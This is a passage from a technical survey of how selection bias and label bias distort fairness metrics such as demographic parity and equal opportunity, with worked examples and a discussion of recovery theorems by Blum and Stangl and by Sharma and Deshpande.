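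The problem also extends beyond Theorem 6.4, which assumes that the chance of staying depends only on group and label. The covariance formula doesn't need that assumption. Suppose that half of a₀'s high members go missing whatever their label, perhaps because a competitor recruits them first. The scores among the remaining people are still 0.8 and 0.2, so an ordinary model learns the correct scores. But the sample now has 50 high people and 100 low people, so the average is 0.4 and the fair model has a DPD of 0.1. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses causal graphs to reach a compatible conclusion. If the features account for any link between selection and the label, the best model for the selected population is also the best for the full one, but its average performance generally still differs between the two.

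Legast and colleagues tested a similar departure from the theorem's assumptions, which they call self-selection. Members of the disadvantaged group with low underlying scores were more likely to drop out, as when less qualified women do not apply for a job in a male-dominated field. The people who remained were unusually well qualified, so the measured disparity made models look fairer than they were. The covariance formula predicts an error in this direction when high scorers are more likely to stay.

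A developer who requires a DPD of zero on the available data in effect assumes that the sample has the right mix of features in each group, or at least that any errors cancel out. Few developers would state this assumption, and it is wrong in most cases of selection bias. Favier and Calders (2025), in *From Implicit to Explicit Assumptions*, argue more generally that fairness methods rely on implicit assumptions about specific properties of the bias, and that choosing the correct model may be difficult while those assumptions remain implicit.

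### A separate case against optimising fairness

*Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) makes a different argument against minimising fairness metrics, which would apply even to perfect data. The argument concerns cherry-picking, which the paper defines as accepting one person and rejecting another from the same group who has a higher chance of a positive label.

Suppose a college wants equal precision for men and women, meaning that the same share of admitted students in each group graduates. Two-thirds of the admitted men graduate. The college admits only 20 women, of whom 18 graduate. It could lower its admission standard and admit another 100 women, of whom perhaps 62 would graduate, bringing the women's rate to 80 in 120. Or it could admit seven more women who are certain to drop out, bringing the rate to 18 in 27. Both options equalise precision at two-thirds, and a college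 that wants few extra students would prefer the second.

Favier and Calders proved that optimising a model can lead to cherry-picking even when nobody intends it. For metrics that compare precision, or another strict measure of performance, there are generally some groups and some overall objective for which every optimal model cherry-picks. The proof shows only that such cases exist. Favier and Calders leave their frequency to future research, but expect them to arise fairly often because the construction relies on a minority group for which predictions are worse.

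The cherry-picking objection behind the paper's subtitle, *Fairness is NOT an Optimization Problem*, does not apply to demographic parity. If a model accepts a weaker candidate and rejects a stronger one from the same group, swapping the two leaves the group's acceptance rate unchanged and improves accuracy. There is therefore always an optimal model that does not cherry-pick, and setting a suitable threshold for each group is enough to obtain one. Favier and Calders prove the same for equal opportunity.

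Overshooting is a different failure, and group thresholds do not prevent it. The classifier that accepted all 60 high members of a₀ and 15 of the low ones never preferred a weaker candidate to a stronger one. It accepted too many people because the target derived from the sample was wrong. In a keynote, Calders (2024) presented the two problems as successive obstacles, arguing that even if all assumptions are right and the optimal model satisfies the fairness criterion on the data, optimising for that criterion can still produce a classifier that meets it by making avoidable mistakes. For this reason, Legast and colleagues excluded methods that combine accuracy and fairness in one training objective from their experiments.

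Favier and Calders recommend first building a well-calibrated classifier, whose scores match the observed frequencies, and then applying any fairness policy as a separate, visible step. This avoids cherry-picking and makes the policy easier to inspect, but it avoids the overshoot only if the policy step corrects for the selection itself. If a developer instead adjusts the group thresholds until the DPD on the selected data is zero, the acceptance rate for group a₀ will be the same 58% as before.

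## Why biased labels leave many models that look equally fair

Label bias, unlike selection bias, leaves each group's mix of features unchanged, which Favier and colleagues write as P_D(x, a) = P(x, a). A model's DPD depends only on its scores and that mix, so with enough data any model has the same DPD on the biased data as on the fair distribution. If the true base rates are equal, the true scores have a DPD of zero on both.

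In the label version of the high-and-low example, assessors mislabelled half of group a₀'s positives, so the group's observed scores are 0.4 and 0.1 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.2. The true scores still average 0.5, the same as in a₁. The fair model therefore minimises the DPD on these data, but so do many others, and a developer who relies on the DPD has no reason to choose the fair one.

### Many corrections, one average

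Suppose the developer trusts a₁'s scores and wants to correct a₀'s. A DPD of zero requires only that a₀'s two scores average 0.5. Doubling the observed scores meets this requirement and recovers the true scores. Adding 0.25 to both observed scores also meets it, as does giving everyone 0.5 or swapping the true scores so that low people get 0.8.

| Scores for group a₀ | High | Low | DPD | Correct decisions by the true labels | Squared distance from the observed scores |
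|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| Doubled (the true scores) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 0.085 |
| Raised by 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 80% | 0.0625 |
| Same for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.085 |
| Swapped | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 0.265 |

A person is accepted if their score exceeds one half. The last column shows how much worse each set of scores fits the recorded labels than the observed scores do, averaged over the group.

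A single equation leaves one of two scores free. If the group had 1,000 distinct combinations of features, the equation would leave 999 scores free.

Choosing among these corrections by accuracy leads to the wrong scores. Among the corrections that bring a₀'s average to 0.5, adding 0.25 fits the recorded labels best, whether the developer measures fit by squared error or by the log loss that logistic regression minimises. By squared error, the true scores fit no better than giving everyone 0.5. If the developer also lets a₁'s scores change, the model with a DPD of zero and the lowest squared error has scores of 0.525 and 0.225 for a₀ and 0.675 and 0.075 for a₁. This correction makes a₁'s scores wrong, although they were right before it.

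Each correction amounts to a guess about whose labels were wrong. The assessors mislabelled 40 high people and 10 low people. Adding 0.25 to both scores is like giving positive labels back to 25 high people and 25 low people. Swapping is like giving positive labels to 70 low people and taking them away from 20 high people. In every case the group gains 50 positive labels, and the DPD depends only on that total.

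This is why Favier and colleagues warned about changing the right patients' labels. Yet they later say that if the true base rates are equal, any model that tries to minimise the DPD under label bias "will indeed approach the fair distribution". Their theorem supports only the weaker claim that the fair distribution is one of the models with a DPD of zero, and that any such model has the right average for a₀ if it has the right average for a₁. The DPD does not determine whether the individual scores are right. In practice, the recorded labels usually help, because moderate label bias preserves the ranking within each group and a model that fits those labels will not swap high and low. In the example, the best-fitting correction gives the right decisions, although it puts a high person's chance at 0.65 instead of 0.8.

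Knowing more about the bias narrows the choice. If assessors only turned positives into negatives, correcting the scores means multiplying them by a constant, and a DPD of zero requires that constant to be 2. If errors could go both ways, another theorem by Favier and colleagues gives every compatible pair of flip chances, v for positives and w for negatives. For a true base rate of 0.5, v must exceed w by 0.5, and the corrected scores must stay between 0 and 1. This allows any w from 0 to 0.1, so the two corrected scores can range from 0.8 and 0.2 (at w = 0) to 1 and 0 (at w = 0.1).

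The theorem also allows the swapped scores, which would mean that assessors reversed every positive label and half of the negative ones. Sharma and Deshpande exclude such cases by assuming that v + w is below 1. With or without this assumption, the theorem rules out 0.65 and 0.35. Random relabelling pulls a group's scores closer together, so undoing it must spread them out. The correction that best fits the recorded labels only adds a constant, which leaves the spread unchanged, so this kind of label bias could never require it.

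If We're All Equal (WAE) held, group would make no difference once the features were known. If a₁'s labels were also unbiased, a₀'s scores would have to be 0.8 and 0.2 as well. Equal base rates are a much weaker assumption and do not determine a₀'s scores.

### Error rates as mixtures

Equal opportunity and equalised odds use the recorded labels directly, so label bias can change the measurements themselves. To see how, take the members of a group whose recorded label is positive, and let q be the share whose true label is positive too. The others are true negatives whose labels flipped. If flips depend only on group and true label, the true positives who kept their label are a random sample of all the group's true positives. A classifier accepts them at its actual true positive rate, and it accepts the mislabelled negatives at its actual false positive rate. Therefore

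measured true positive rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

If p is the group's true base rate, then

q = (1 − v) p / ((1 − v) p + w (1 − p))

Sharma and Deshpande prove this mixture formula and a matching one for negatives. If q′ is the share of recorded negatives who are truly negative, the second formula is equivalent to

measured false positive rate = q′ × false positive rate + (1 − q′) × true positive rate

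When assessors only turn positives into negatives, w is zero and q is 1. The measured true positive rate is then correct however many labels they change, because they remove people from the recorded positives at random and add nobody. In the label version, 40 of a₀'s 50 recorded positives are high, so a classifier that accepts everyone who is high has a measured true positive rate of 0.8, which is also the actual rate. The measured false positive rate is wrong because only 100 of the 150 recorded negatives are truly negative. It is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.4, twice the actual rate.

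Now suppose that assessors record all of a₀'s positives correctly but record half of its negatives as positive. The group has 150 recorded positives, of whom 100 are truly positive. The measured true positive rate is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the measured false positive rate is correct. The table shows the same classifier under each set of labels. Precision is the share of accepted people whose label is positive.

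| Classifier that accepts high, group a₀ | True labels | Half of positives recorded as negative | Half of negatives recorded as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Group a₁ has the first column's values in every case. The fair classifier therefore satisfies equal opportunity when assessors mark a₀ down, and the recovery theorems for that constraint build on this property. When assessors mark a₀ up, the same classifier appears to miss more of a₀'s positives than of a₁'s. A developer could close this apparent gap by also accepting half of a₀'s low people, which would raise a₀'s measured true positive rate to 0.8. Its actual true positive rate would then be 0.9 and its false positive rate 0.6, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in a₁.

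### Constraints under uneven noise

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, describe an extreme form of this harm. They consider two groups with identical distributions, one with clean labels and one whose labels flip with the same probability in both directions. They argue that if the measured true positive rates must be equal, the classifier will accept positives and negatives at the same rate, so its predictions are uninformative.

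The mixture formula explains this result for a classifier that applies one rule to both groups and therefore has the same actual rates in both. The measured true positive rate equals the actual one in the clean group, but in the noisy group it is a blend of the actual true and false positive rates. The two measured rates can match only if the actual true and false positive rates are equal. A classifier with a separate cut-off for each group can instead match the measured rates by accepting more people from the noisy group, but that creates a real difference between the groups.

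Wang and colleagues also give an example in which a fairness constraint equalises the measured rates but not the true ones. Group A has 400 people with correct labels, and group B has 600 people, a quarter of whom are mislabelled. The single rule that is most accurate on the recorded labels classifies everyone in A correctly and finds two-thirds of B's true positives. If the true positive rates measured on those labels must be equal, the most accurate rule finds half of the recorded positives in each group. By the true labels, it finds half of A's positives and still two-thirds of B's, so the constraint makes A worse off without helping B.

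One experiment introduced label bias into Adult, a US census dataset for predicting income, by flipping 30% of women's labels at random and leaving men's labels unchanged. It then trained one classifier without a fairness constraint and another constrained to have equal true positive rates for women and men.

| Adult dataset, noise in women's labels only | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
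|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

In this experiment, the constraint reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 4.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but made the classifier less accurate for both. Men lost more accuracy than women, even though their labels were clean. The constrained classifier accepts most people of either sex, whatever their true label.

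In a larger set of experiments, Wang and colleagues gave each group its own flip rates, trained logistic regressions that had to satisfy equalised odds on the noisy labels, and tested them on clean labels. They measured the largest difference between groups in either error rate. On the Adult dataset, this difference was 8.4 percentage points after training on noisy labels, compared with 0.5 after training on clean labels under the same constraint. Accuracy was 76% with noisy labels and 84% with clean ones. Training on noisy labels increased the difference in all six settings, by 0.7 to 7.9 points.

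On Adult, the researchers flipped 55% of men's positive labels and 35% of their negative ones, which left little information in the men's labels. But even when they flipped only 10% of women's labels and none of men's, the difference rose from 0.5 to 3.9 points. These experiments show that satisfying equalised odds on noisy labels does not ensure it on true ones. Whether the constraint caused the remaining difference is unclear, because the experiments include no unconstrained model trained on the same noisy labels.

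Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the exact size of that difference, but their derivation conflicts with the mixture formula. It assumes that, once the recorded label is known, a classifier's prediction gives no further information about the true label. This is wrong for any classifier with useful features. In the label version of the running example, their formula gives a true positive rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, but the actual rate is 0.8.

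The same assumption underlies the paper's conclusion that a developer can ignore the noise if both groups have the same flip rates. Under the mixture formula, the base rates must also be equal, because q depends on p. Suppose 30% of positive labels and 30% of negative labels are flipped in each group, and a classifier has an actual true positive rate of 0.8 and an actual false positive rate of 0.2 in both. Its measured true positive rate is 0.62 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.42 in a group with a base rate of 0.2. The paper's broader conclusion still holds, since groups with different shares of wrong labels will generally have different actual error rates when their measured rates are equal.

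### When the wrong labels are not a random sample

The mixture formula assumes that every true positive in a group is equally likely to be mislabelled. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) drops this assumption. It examines tools that US courts use to predict reoffending. Developers train and test these tools on rearrests, so a person who reoffends without being arrested counts as not having reoffended. The positive label here is the unfavourable outcome.

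For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues assume that there are no false arrests and that black defendants' records are accurate. They then ask what would follow if a certain percentage of white defendants were hidden reoffenders. Without assuming anything about which defendants these are, they calculate the most extreme results that any choice of people could produce.

Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. The tool's defenders replied that it was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had the same rearrest rate whatever their race. Fogliato and colleagues found that this defence is fragile:

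- If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail a standard regression test of calibration. At 7%, it could fail whoever they were.
- A second test compares rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels. Just 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough to fail it if all of them had a score of 8.
- If at most a tenth of the white reoffenders at any score level could be hidden, 30 would be enough.

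A few wrong labels could also make a disparity appear where none exists. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 3% of white offenders were hidden reoffenders, the tool could be well calibrated. In the test by score level, good calibration would require 1,001 hidden reoffenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders.

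The analysis also shows that mislabelling can bias the measured true positive rate when it is not random. COMPAS missed 48% of the white defendants who were rearrested. If the white reoffenders who were not rearrested were a random sample of all white reoffenders, the 48% figure would hold for the whole group. If they tended to have lower scores than those who were caught, COMPAS would have missed a larger share of white reoffenders, and the difference from black defendants would be larger than measured. Fogliato and colleagues consider it unlikely that these hidden reoffenders had higher scores.

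If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, both groups would have the same reoffence rate. But for most choices of which white defendants those were, the differences in error rates and precision between the groups would be even larger than the measured ones.

These results are bounds, and the most extreme cases, such as every hidden reoffender having a score of 8, are implausible. But the bounds show that we can infer little about calibration for reoffending from a calibration result for rearrest without good evidence about who avoids arrest.

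### Comparing two sets of labels

Most of the experiments above inject errors into labels that the researchers treat as correct. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also does this. It uses seven datasets, flips an increasing share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels in the training data, and tests on the original labels. It reports that label bias can be especially harmful alongside proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. This makes sense because a model can lower one group's scores only if it can tell who belongs to that group.

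In medical imaging, researchers sometimes have two sets of labels for the same images, one from experts and one from software. The following studies use segmentation models, which outline a tumour or an organ. Researchers score each outline by its overlap with a reference outline, and the fairness gap is the difference in average overlap between groups. Unlike a DPD, this gap measures performance, but it has the same weakness as the error rates above, because an error in the reference looks like an error by the model.

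Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied breast tumour scans. Their model's overlap score against expert outlines was 0.040 lower for patients aged 40 and under than for the oldest group. Against software outlines, the same model's gap was 0.056, which is 40% larger. They call this exaggeration of the disparity the "biased ruler" effect. When they trained a model on the software outlines instead, its gap against the expert outlines rose to 0.066.

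A flawed reference can also make a gap look smaller but more certain. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, audited a model that outlines the bones and discs of the neck. They scored its predictions for 76 scans against expert outlines and again against outlines from a second model. None of the 63 statistical tests found a significant difference between groups with the expert outlines, but 11 did with the second model's outlines, all between age groups. Yet the gap between the best- and worst-scoring age groups was 0.6 points on a 100-point scale with the second model's outlines, down from 2.7 with the expert outlines.

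Both models had learned partly from the same expert outlines and made similar mistakes, so their outlines agreed closely. Scores within each age group therefore varied only about a quarter as much, which made a tiny difference statistically significant. Juni and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance, and stating where the reference labels came from.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) shrank the reference outlines for a growing share of the women in a dataset of face images. As that share rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the actual gap, calculated from the original outlines, rose from 5.5 to 17.0. A developer who saw only the measured gap would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

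They also trained models with pixel-by-pixel penalties for violating demographic parity, equalised odds or both. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the actual gap was 5.5 points without a penalty and between 5.6 and 5.8 with one. The penalties did better on images of skin lesions, where they reduced the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to between 13.1 and 13.9. But the average overlap also fell, from 81.7% to just under 80%.

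## When a fairness constraint recovers the right classifier

A developer who imposes the right fairness constraint can sometimes undo the effect of bias without knowing how severe the bias was. Blum and Stangl proved this for equal opportunity. A constraint can only lower a model's accuracy on undistorted data, but it can stop a model trained on biased data from fitting the bias, so even a developer who cares only about accuracy on the true labels may want one. In this section, recovery means finding the best classifier under P, even if the true scores remain unknown.

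### The model

Blum and Stangl assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong about a share e of people, with e below one half. Its errors are spread evenly, so everyone it accepts has a true score of 1 − e and everyone it rejects has a true score of e. Both groups therefore have the same base rate. The high-and-low example fits this model with e = 0.2, where high people score 0.8 and low people score 0.2. Here, "high" means a true score of 1 − e and "low" means a true score of e, for any value of e.

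The features that make someone high may differ between the groups. If they were the same, the developer could train on group a₁ alone and apply the resulting classifier to everyone.

Bias affects only group a₀, which makes up a share r of the population before anyone is dropped from the data. The bias follows the combined model described earlier, in which b+ and b− are the probabilities of staying in the data and v is the probability of being mislabelled. The developer has unlimited data and picks the classifier with the lowest error rate on the recorded labels, among all those with equal true positive rates across groups on the biased data.

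Equal base rates are a strong assumption. Blum and Stangl concede that it may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest them at very different rates.

### The two inequalities

Theorem 4.1 in Blum and Stangl guarantees recovery under equal opportunity if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r [(1 − e) b+ (1 − 2v) − e b−] > 0

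(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r [(1 − e) b− − e b+ (1 − 2v)] > 0

Both expressions compare counts of positive and negative labels. Among a₁'s high people, a share 1 − e are positive and a share e are negative, so positives exceed negatives by 1 − 2e per person. The square bracket in the first line is the corresponding surplus for a₀'s high people after the bias. The first inequality therefore requires that recorded positives outnumber negatives among the high people of both groups combined. The second requires that recorded negatives outnumber positives among the low people of both groups combined.

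An ordinary learner treats each group separately and rejects the high people in a₀ once their own surplus turns negative. Equal opportunity links the decisions for the two groups, so a₁'s clean labels can outweigh a₀'s biased ones.

In the label version of the running example, the groups are equally large and assessors mislabelled half of a₀'s positives. The surplus is 0.6 for a₁'s high people and −0.2 for a₀'s, so the first expression is 0.2. An unconstrained model trained on these data rejects everyone in a₀, while a model constrained to equal opportunity makes the right decisions. The constrained model would remain right until assessors mislabelled three-quarters of a₀'s positives, whereas the unconstrained model fails at three-eighths. In the selection version, the constrained model is right however many positives are missing, as long as some remain.

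A smaller disadvantaged group makes recovery easier, because a₁ then has more weight. Blum and Stangl calculate that if a₀ is at most a third of the population and e is below 1/4, both inequalities hold for every b+, b− and v, provided some positives stay in the data with their labels unchanged. If a₀ is at most a quarter of the population, the same holds for any e below 1/3.

### Why only three classifiers matter

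The first step of the proof is to show that the right classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. This holds because, as shown earlier, a classifier's measured true positive rate doesn't change when positives are missing or recorded as negative.

We still have to show that no other classifier satisfying the constraint has fewer recorded errors. Another classifier can differ from the right one by accepting some low people, rejecting some high people, or both. Doing both adds unnecessary errors. With e = 0.4, three low people include on average 1.2 positives and 1.8 negatives, while two high people include 1.2 positives and 0.8 negatives. Rejecting the three low people and accepting the two high people instead therefore leaves the true positive rate unchanged and saves one error. In a₀, the same exchange still reduces recorded errors, by b−.

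After all such exchanges, each group's classifier differs from the right one in at most one way, and equal opportunity requires the differences to match. If the classifier rejects a tenth of the high people in a₁, it must also reject a tenth of those in a₀.

Recorded errors rise or fall in proportion to the size of this common departure, so the minimum is always at an extreme. This leaves three candidates: the right classifier, "reject everyone" and "accept everyone". Comparing the right classifier with "reject everyone" gives the first inequality. If it fails, the constrained learner rejects everyone in both groups. Comparing the right classifier with "accept everyone" gives the second. If that fails, the learner accepts everyone, which can happen only when negatives go missing more often than positives.

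### A case on each side of the line

Suppose e is 0.4, so the features are weak, and four-fifths of a₀'s positives are missing (b+ = 0.2, b− = 1, v = 0). The surplus is 0.2 for a₁'s high people and 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.28 for a₀'s. If a₀ is a third of the population, the first expression is

2/3 × 0.2 − 1/3 × 0.28 = 0.04

If a₀ is half of the population, it is

1/2 × 0.2 − 1/2 × 0.28 = −0.04

The second expression is comfortably positive in both cases, at 0.31 and 0.36.

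To see the errors behind these figures, suppose a₁ has 2,000 people and half of each group is high. When a₀ starts with 1,000 people, 500 are high, and 300 of those are positive. Only 60 of these positives remain, along with all 200 negatives. The table shows the total recorded errors across both groups.

| Classifier | a₀ starts with 1,000 people (r = 1/3) | a₀ starts with 2,000 people (r = 1/2) |
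|---|---|---|
| Right classifier | 800 + 240 = 1,040 | 800 + 480 = 1,280 |
| Reject everyone | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 |
| Right in a₁, reject all of a₀ | 800 + 100 = 900 | 800 + 200 = 1,000 |

The last row has the fewest errors, so an unconstrained learner would choose it. It violates equal opportunity because it finds 60% of a₁'s positives and none of a₀'s. Once the constraint excludes it, the right classifier has the fewest errors in the first column, and "reject everyone" has the fewest in the second. The two tie when a₀ is 5/12 of the population.

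When the inequality fails, the constraint makes the classifier less accurate. By the true labels, the right classifier is correct for 60% of people in each group. The unconstrained model in the second column is correct for 60% of a₁ and 50% of a₀. The constrained model is correct for 50% of both, so the constraint lowers accuracy for a₁ without raising it for a₀.

### Other constraints, and reweighting

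Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with equalised odds, demographic parity and reweighting. In reweighting, the developer gives a₀'s recorded positives extra weight until their ratio to a₀'s recorded negatives matches the ratio in a₁, and then trains an ordinary model with no fairness constraint. The table shows which methods recover the right classifier. It differs from Blum and Stangl's conclusions only for demographic parity under mislabelling, for reasons given below.

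| Method | Positives missing from a₀ | Positives in a₀ mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if both inequalities hold | Yes, if both inequalities hold | Yes, if both inequalities hold |
| Equalised odds | Yes, if both inequalities hold | No: the right classifier's measured false positive rate is too high in a₀ | No, for the same reason |
| Demographic parity | No: the right classifier accepts too small a share of a₀'s sample | Yes, if both inequalities hold | No: selection still changes a₀'s mix of features |
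| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No: the two biases can cancel out in a₀'s observed base rate |

Equalised odds fails under mislabelling because the right classifier's measured false positive rate rises in a₀. In the label version, it rises to 0.4, compared with 0.2 in a₁, so requiring equal rates rules out the right classifier. Missing positives do not cause this problem, because selection leaves the false positive and false negative rates unchanged.

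Reweighting recovers the true scores under only one of the two biases. If half of a₀'s positives are missing, counting each remaining positive twice restores the original distribution, including the true scores. If assessors instead mislabelled half of a₀'s positives as negatives, a₀ has 50 recorded positives and 150 recorded negatives, so each positive needs a weight of 3. High people then have a weighted total of 120 positives and 60 negatives, and low people have 30 and 90. The model still makes the right decisions, but its scores are 2/3 and 1/4 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.2.

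When both biases act, a₀'s observed base rate can look normal while many of its labels are wrong. In a variation on an example from Blum and Stangl, the features predict the true labels perfectly, and a₀ has 100 positives and 300 negatives, the same proportion as a₁. All the positives stay in the data, but assessors mislabel 60 of them, and only 60 of the negatives stay. The data now contain 40 recorded positives and 120 recorded negatives, which is still one in four, so reweighting changes nothing. But because 60 of the 100 true positives are labelled negative, the model rejects all 100. Equal opportunity recovers the right classifier here unless a₀ is more than five-sixths of the population.

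The published 2020 version of the paper adds calibration. A yes-or-no classifier is calibrated if the share of positives among the people it accepts is the same in both groups, and so is the share among the people it rejects. Blum and Stangl found that when positives are missing, requiring calibration can amplify the bias and be worse than no intervention. In the selection version of the running example, an ordinary model happens to make the right decisions. But only two-thirds of the people it accepts from a₀ are positive in the data, compared with 80% in a₁, so the right classifier looks miscalibrated. The most accurate calibrated classifier on these data accepts five-sevenths of a₀'s high people, while in a₁ it accepts all the high people and two-sevenths of the low ones. Applied to the full population, it accepts 36% of a₀ and 64% of a₁, when it should accept 50% of each.

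### A conflict over demographic parity

Blum and Stangl leave demographic parity out of their table because they consider it inadequate even when the features predict perfectly. In their example, half of each group is positive, and half of a₀'s positives are missing from the sample. The right classifier then accepts 1/3 of a₀'s sample and 1/2 of a₁'s. This violates parity, so the developer cannot recover that classifier by enforcing parity on the sample.

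Sharma and Deshpande nevertheless prove necessary and sufficient conditions for demographic parity to recover the right classifier (Theorem 7 in the preprint, Theorem 4.3 in the conference version). With the figures from that example (e = 0, b+ = 1/2, b− = 1, v = 0), the two expressions in their conditions equal 0.5 and 1. Both are positive, so the theorem implies recovery in the same case that Blum and Stangl use to show failure.

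The explanation is that the proof treats averages over the original data and the biased data as interchangeable. Sharma and Deshpande write the original and biased features with the same symbol whenever the bias leaves the features unchanged. Their appendix uses that symbol throughout, even though missing positives change a₀'s mix of features. A later step equates a classifier's acceptance rate on the biased data with its rate on the original data, which is false whenever b+ and b− differ. The theorem is correct for a developer who measures acceptance rates on the original population, but it does not apply to one who measures them on the biased sample.

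Rearranged, the conditions are easier to read:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r (2 × a₀'s observed score for high − 1) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r (1 − 2 × a₀'s observed score for low) > 0

They describe a procedure that a developer could follow. The developer learns scores from the biased data and applies them to a representative sample of both groups, which needs no labels. Among the cut-offs that satisfy parity on that sample, the developer chooses those with the highest accuracy according to the scores. In the selection version, a₀'s observed scores are 2/3 and 1/9, both expressions are positive, and the procedure accepts exactly the high people. If the biased sample is used instead, the best classifier under parity also accepts 15 of a₀'s 90 low people, as calculated earlier.

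Parity and equal opportunity can give different results even when the sample is representative. When e = 0.4 and a₀ makes up a third of the population, the observed score of a₀'s high people is 60/260, or 0.23. The first parity expression is then about −0.05, so parity fails to recover the right classifier, although equal opportunity on the biased data does recover it.

Sharma and Deshpande are right about parity under mislabelling, and Blum and Stangl are wrong. Mislabelling does not change acceptance rates, so the right classifier still satisfies parity on the biased data. The conditions for parity then reduce algebraically to the two inequalities for equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl write that parity has "similar limitations" under mislabelling, but their only worked example involves people missing from the data.

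### A price for each percentage point

Sharma and Deshpande reproved the equal opportunity result with a method that extends more easily. The most accurate classifier under the constraint gives each group its own cut-off, and a single number, the Lagrange multiplier, sets both. In the learner's objective, each percentage point of a₀'s true positive rate counts as a fixed number of extra correct labels, and each point of a₁'s counts as the same number fewer. The multiplier determines that number.

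In the case with e = 0.4 and 1,000 people in a₀, accepting that group's high people loses 140 correct labels, as measured by the biased record, and raises the group's true positive rate by 60 points. This is justified if a point is worth more than 2.33 labels. Accepting a₁'s high people gains 200 correct labels but uses up 60 points, so it is justified if a point is worth less than 3.33 labels. Any value between those limits produces the right classifier. When a₀ has 2,000 people, the first limit doubles to 4.67 and no value works for both groups.

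This shows that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. Blum and Stangl had already noted that their theorem was tight in this sense, because one of the trivial classifiers does better whenever either inequality fails.

### When errors are not uniform

Real scores take more than two values, but the proof still works if nobody has a true score between e and 1 − e. Every cut-off in that range then gives the same decisions, so the cut-offs need not be exact. Sharma and Deshpande therefore allow the chance of error to vary from person to person up to some maximum below one half, a condition known as Massart noise. The same two inequalities are then sufficient, with e set to that maximum.

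The opening example of 400 people fits this version. Its true scores were 0.6 and 0.1, so the largest chance of error is 0.4. Without a constraint, assessors can relabel up to one in six positives before the decisions change. Equal opportunity raises that limit to one in three. The earlier table used 40%, which is above the limit, so rejecting everyone beat the right classifier. At 20%, the constraint would have corrected the decisions.

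For the constraint to recover the right classifier, that classifier must satisfy equal opportunity in the fair distribution. Sharma and Deshpande treat this as a consequence of equal base rates and equal acceptance rates, but it does not follow when errors vary. Suppose the true scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in group a₁ and 0.8 and 0.2 in group a₀, and half of each group has the higher score. Both base rates are 0.5 and the right classifier accepts half of each group, but it accepts 90% of a₁'s positives and 80% of a₀'s. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity rejects one in nine of a₁'s higher scorers, so the constraint fails to recover the right classifier even on perfectly clean data.

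Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, examine which distributions avoid this. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier on it is exactly fair, whatever the relative cost of false positives and false negatives. The fair distribution in Blum and Stangl's model is ideal by construction. For a single feature that follows a normal distribution within each group and label, Sharma and colleagues proved that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity exactly when three things match across the groups:

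- the base rate;
- the distance between the average positive and the average negative, measured in standard deviations;
- the ratio of the positives' standard deviation to the negatives'.

A fairness constraint can still recover the right classifier when one group has lower test scores overall, as long as the test separates qualified from unqualified people equally well in both groups. A test that is less informative for one group does not meet this condition.

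### Abstaining, and restricted models

Many datasets have no gap, because plenty of people have true scores near one half. Sharma and Deshpande create one by comparing the constrained classifier with a classifier that may abstain, for instance by passing difficult cases to a human. If the penalty for abstaining is d times the penalty for an error, the best such classifier accepts people with true scores of at least 1 − d, rejects those with scores of at most d, and abstains on everyone between. They prove that if this classifier satisfies equal opportunity and the two inequalities hold with d in place of e, then the constrained classifier trained on biased data makes the same decisions wherever the abstaining classifier does not abstain.

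The guarantee can leave out many people. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and d is 0.2, the abstaining classifier decides only 40% of cases. Raising d to 0.4 lets it decide 80%, but the inequalities then allow much less bias.

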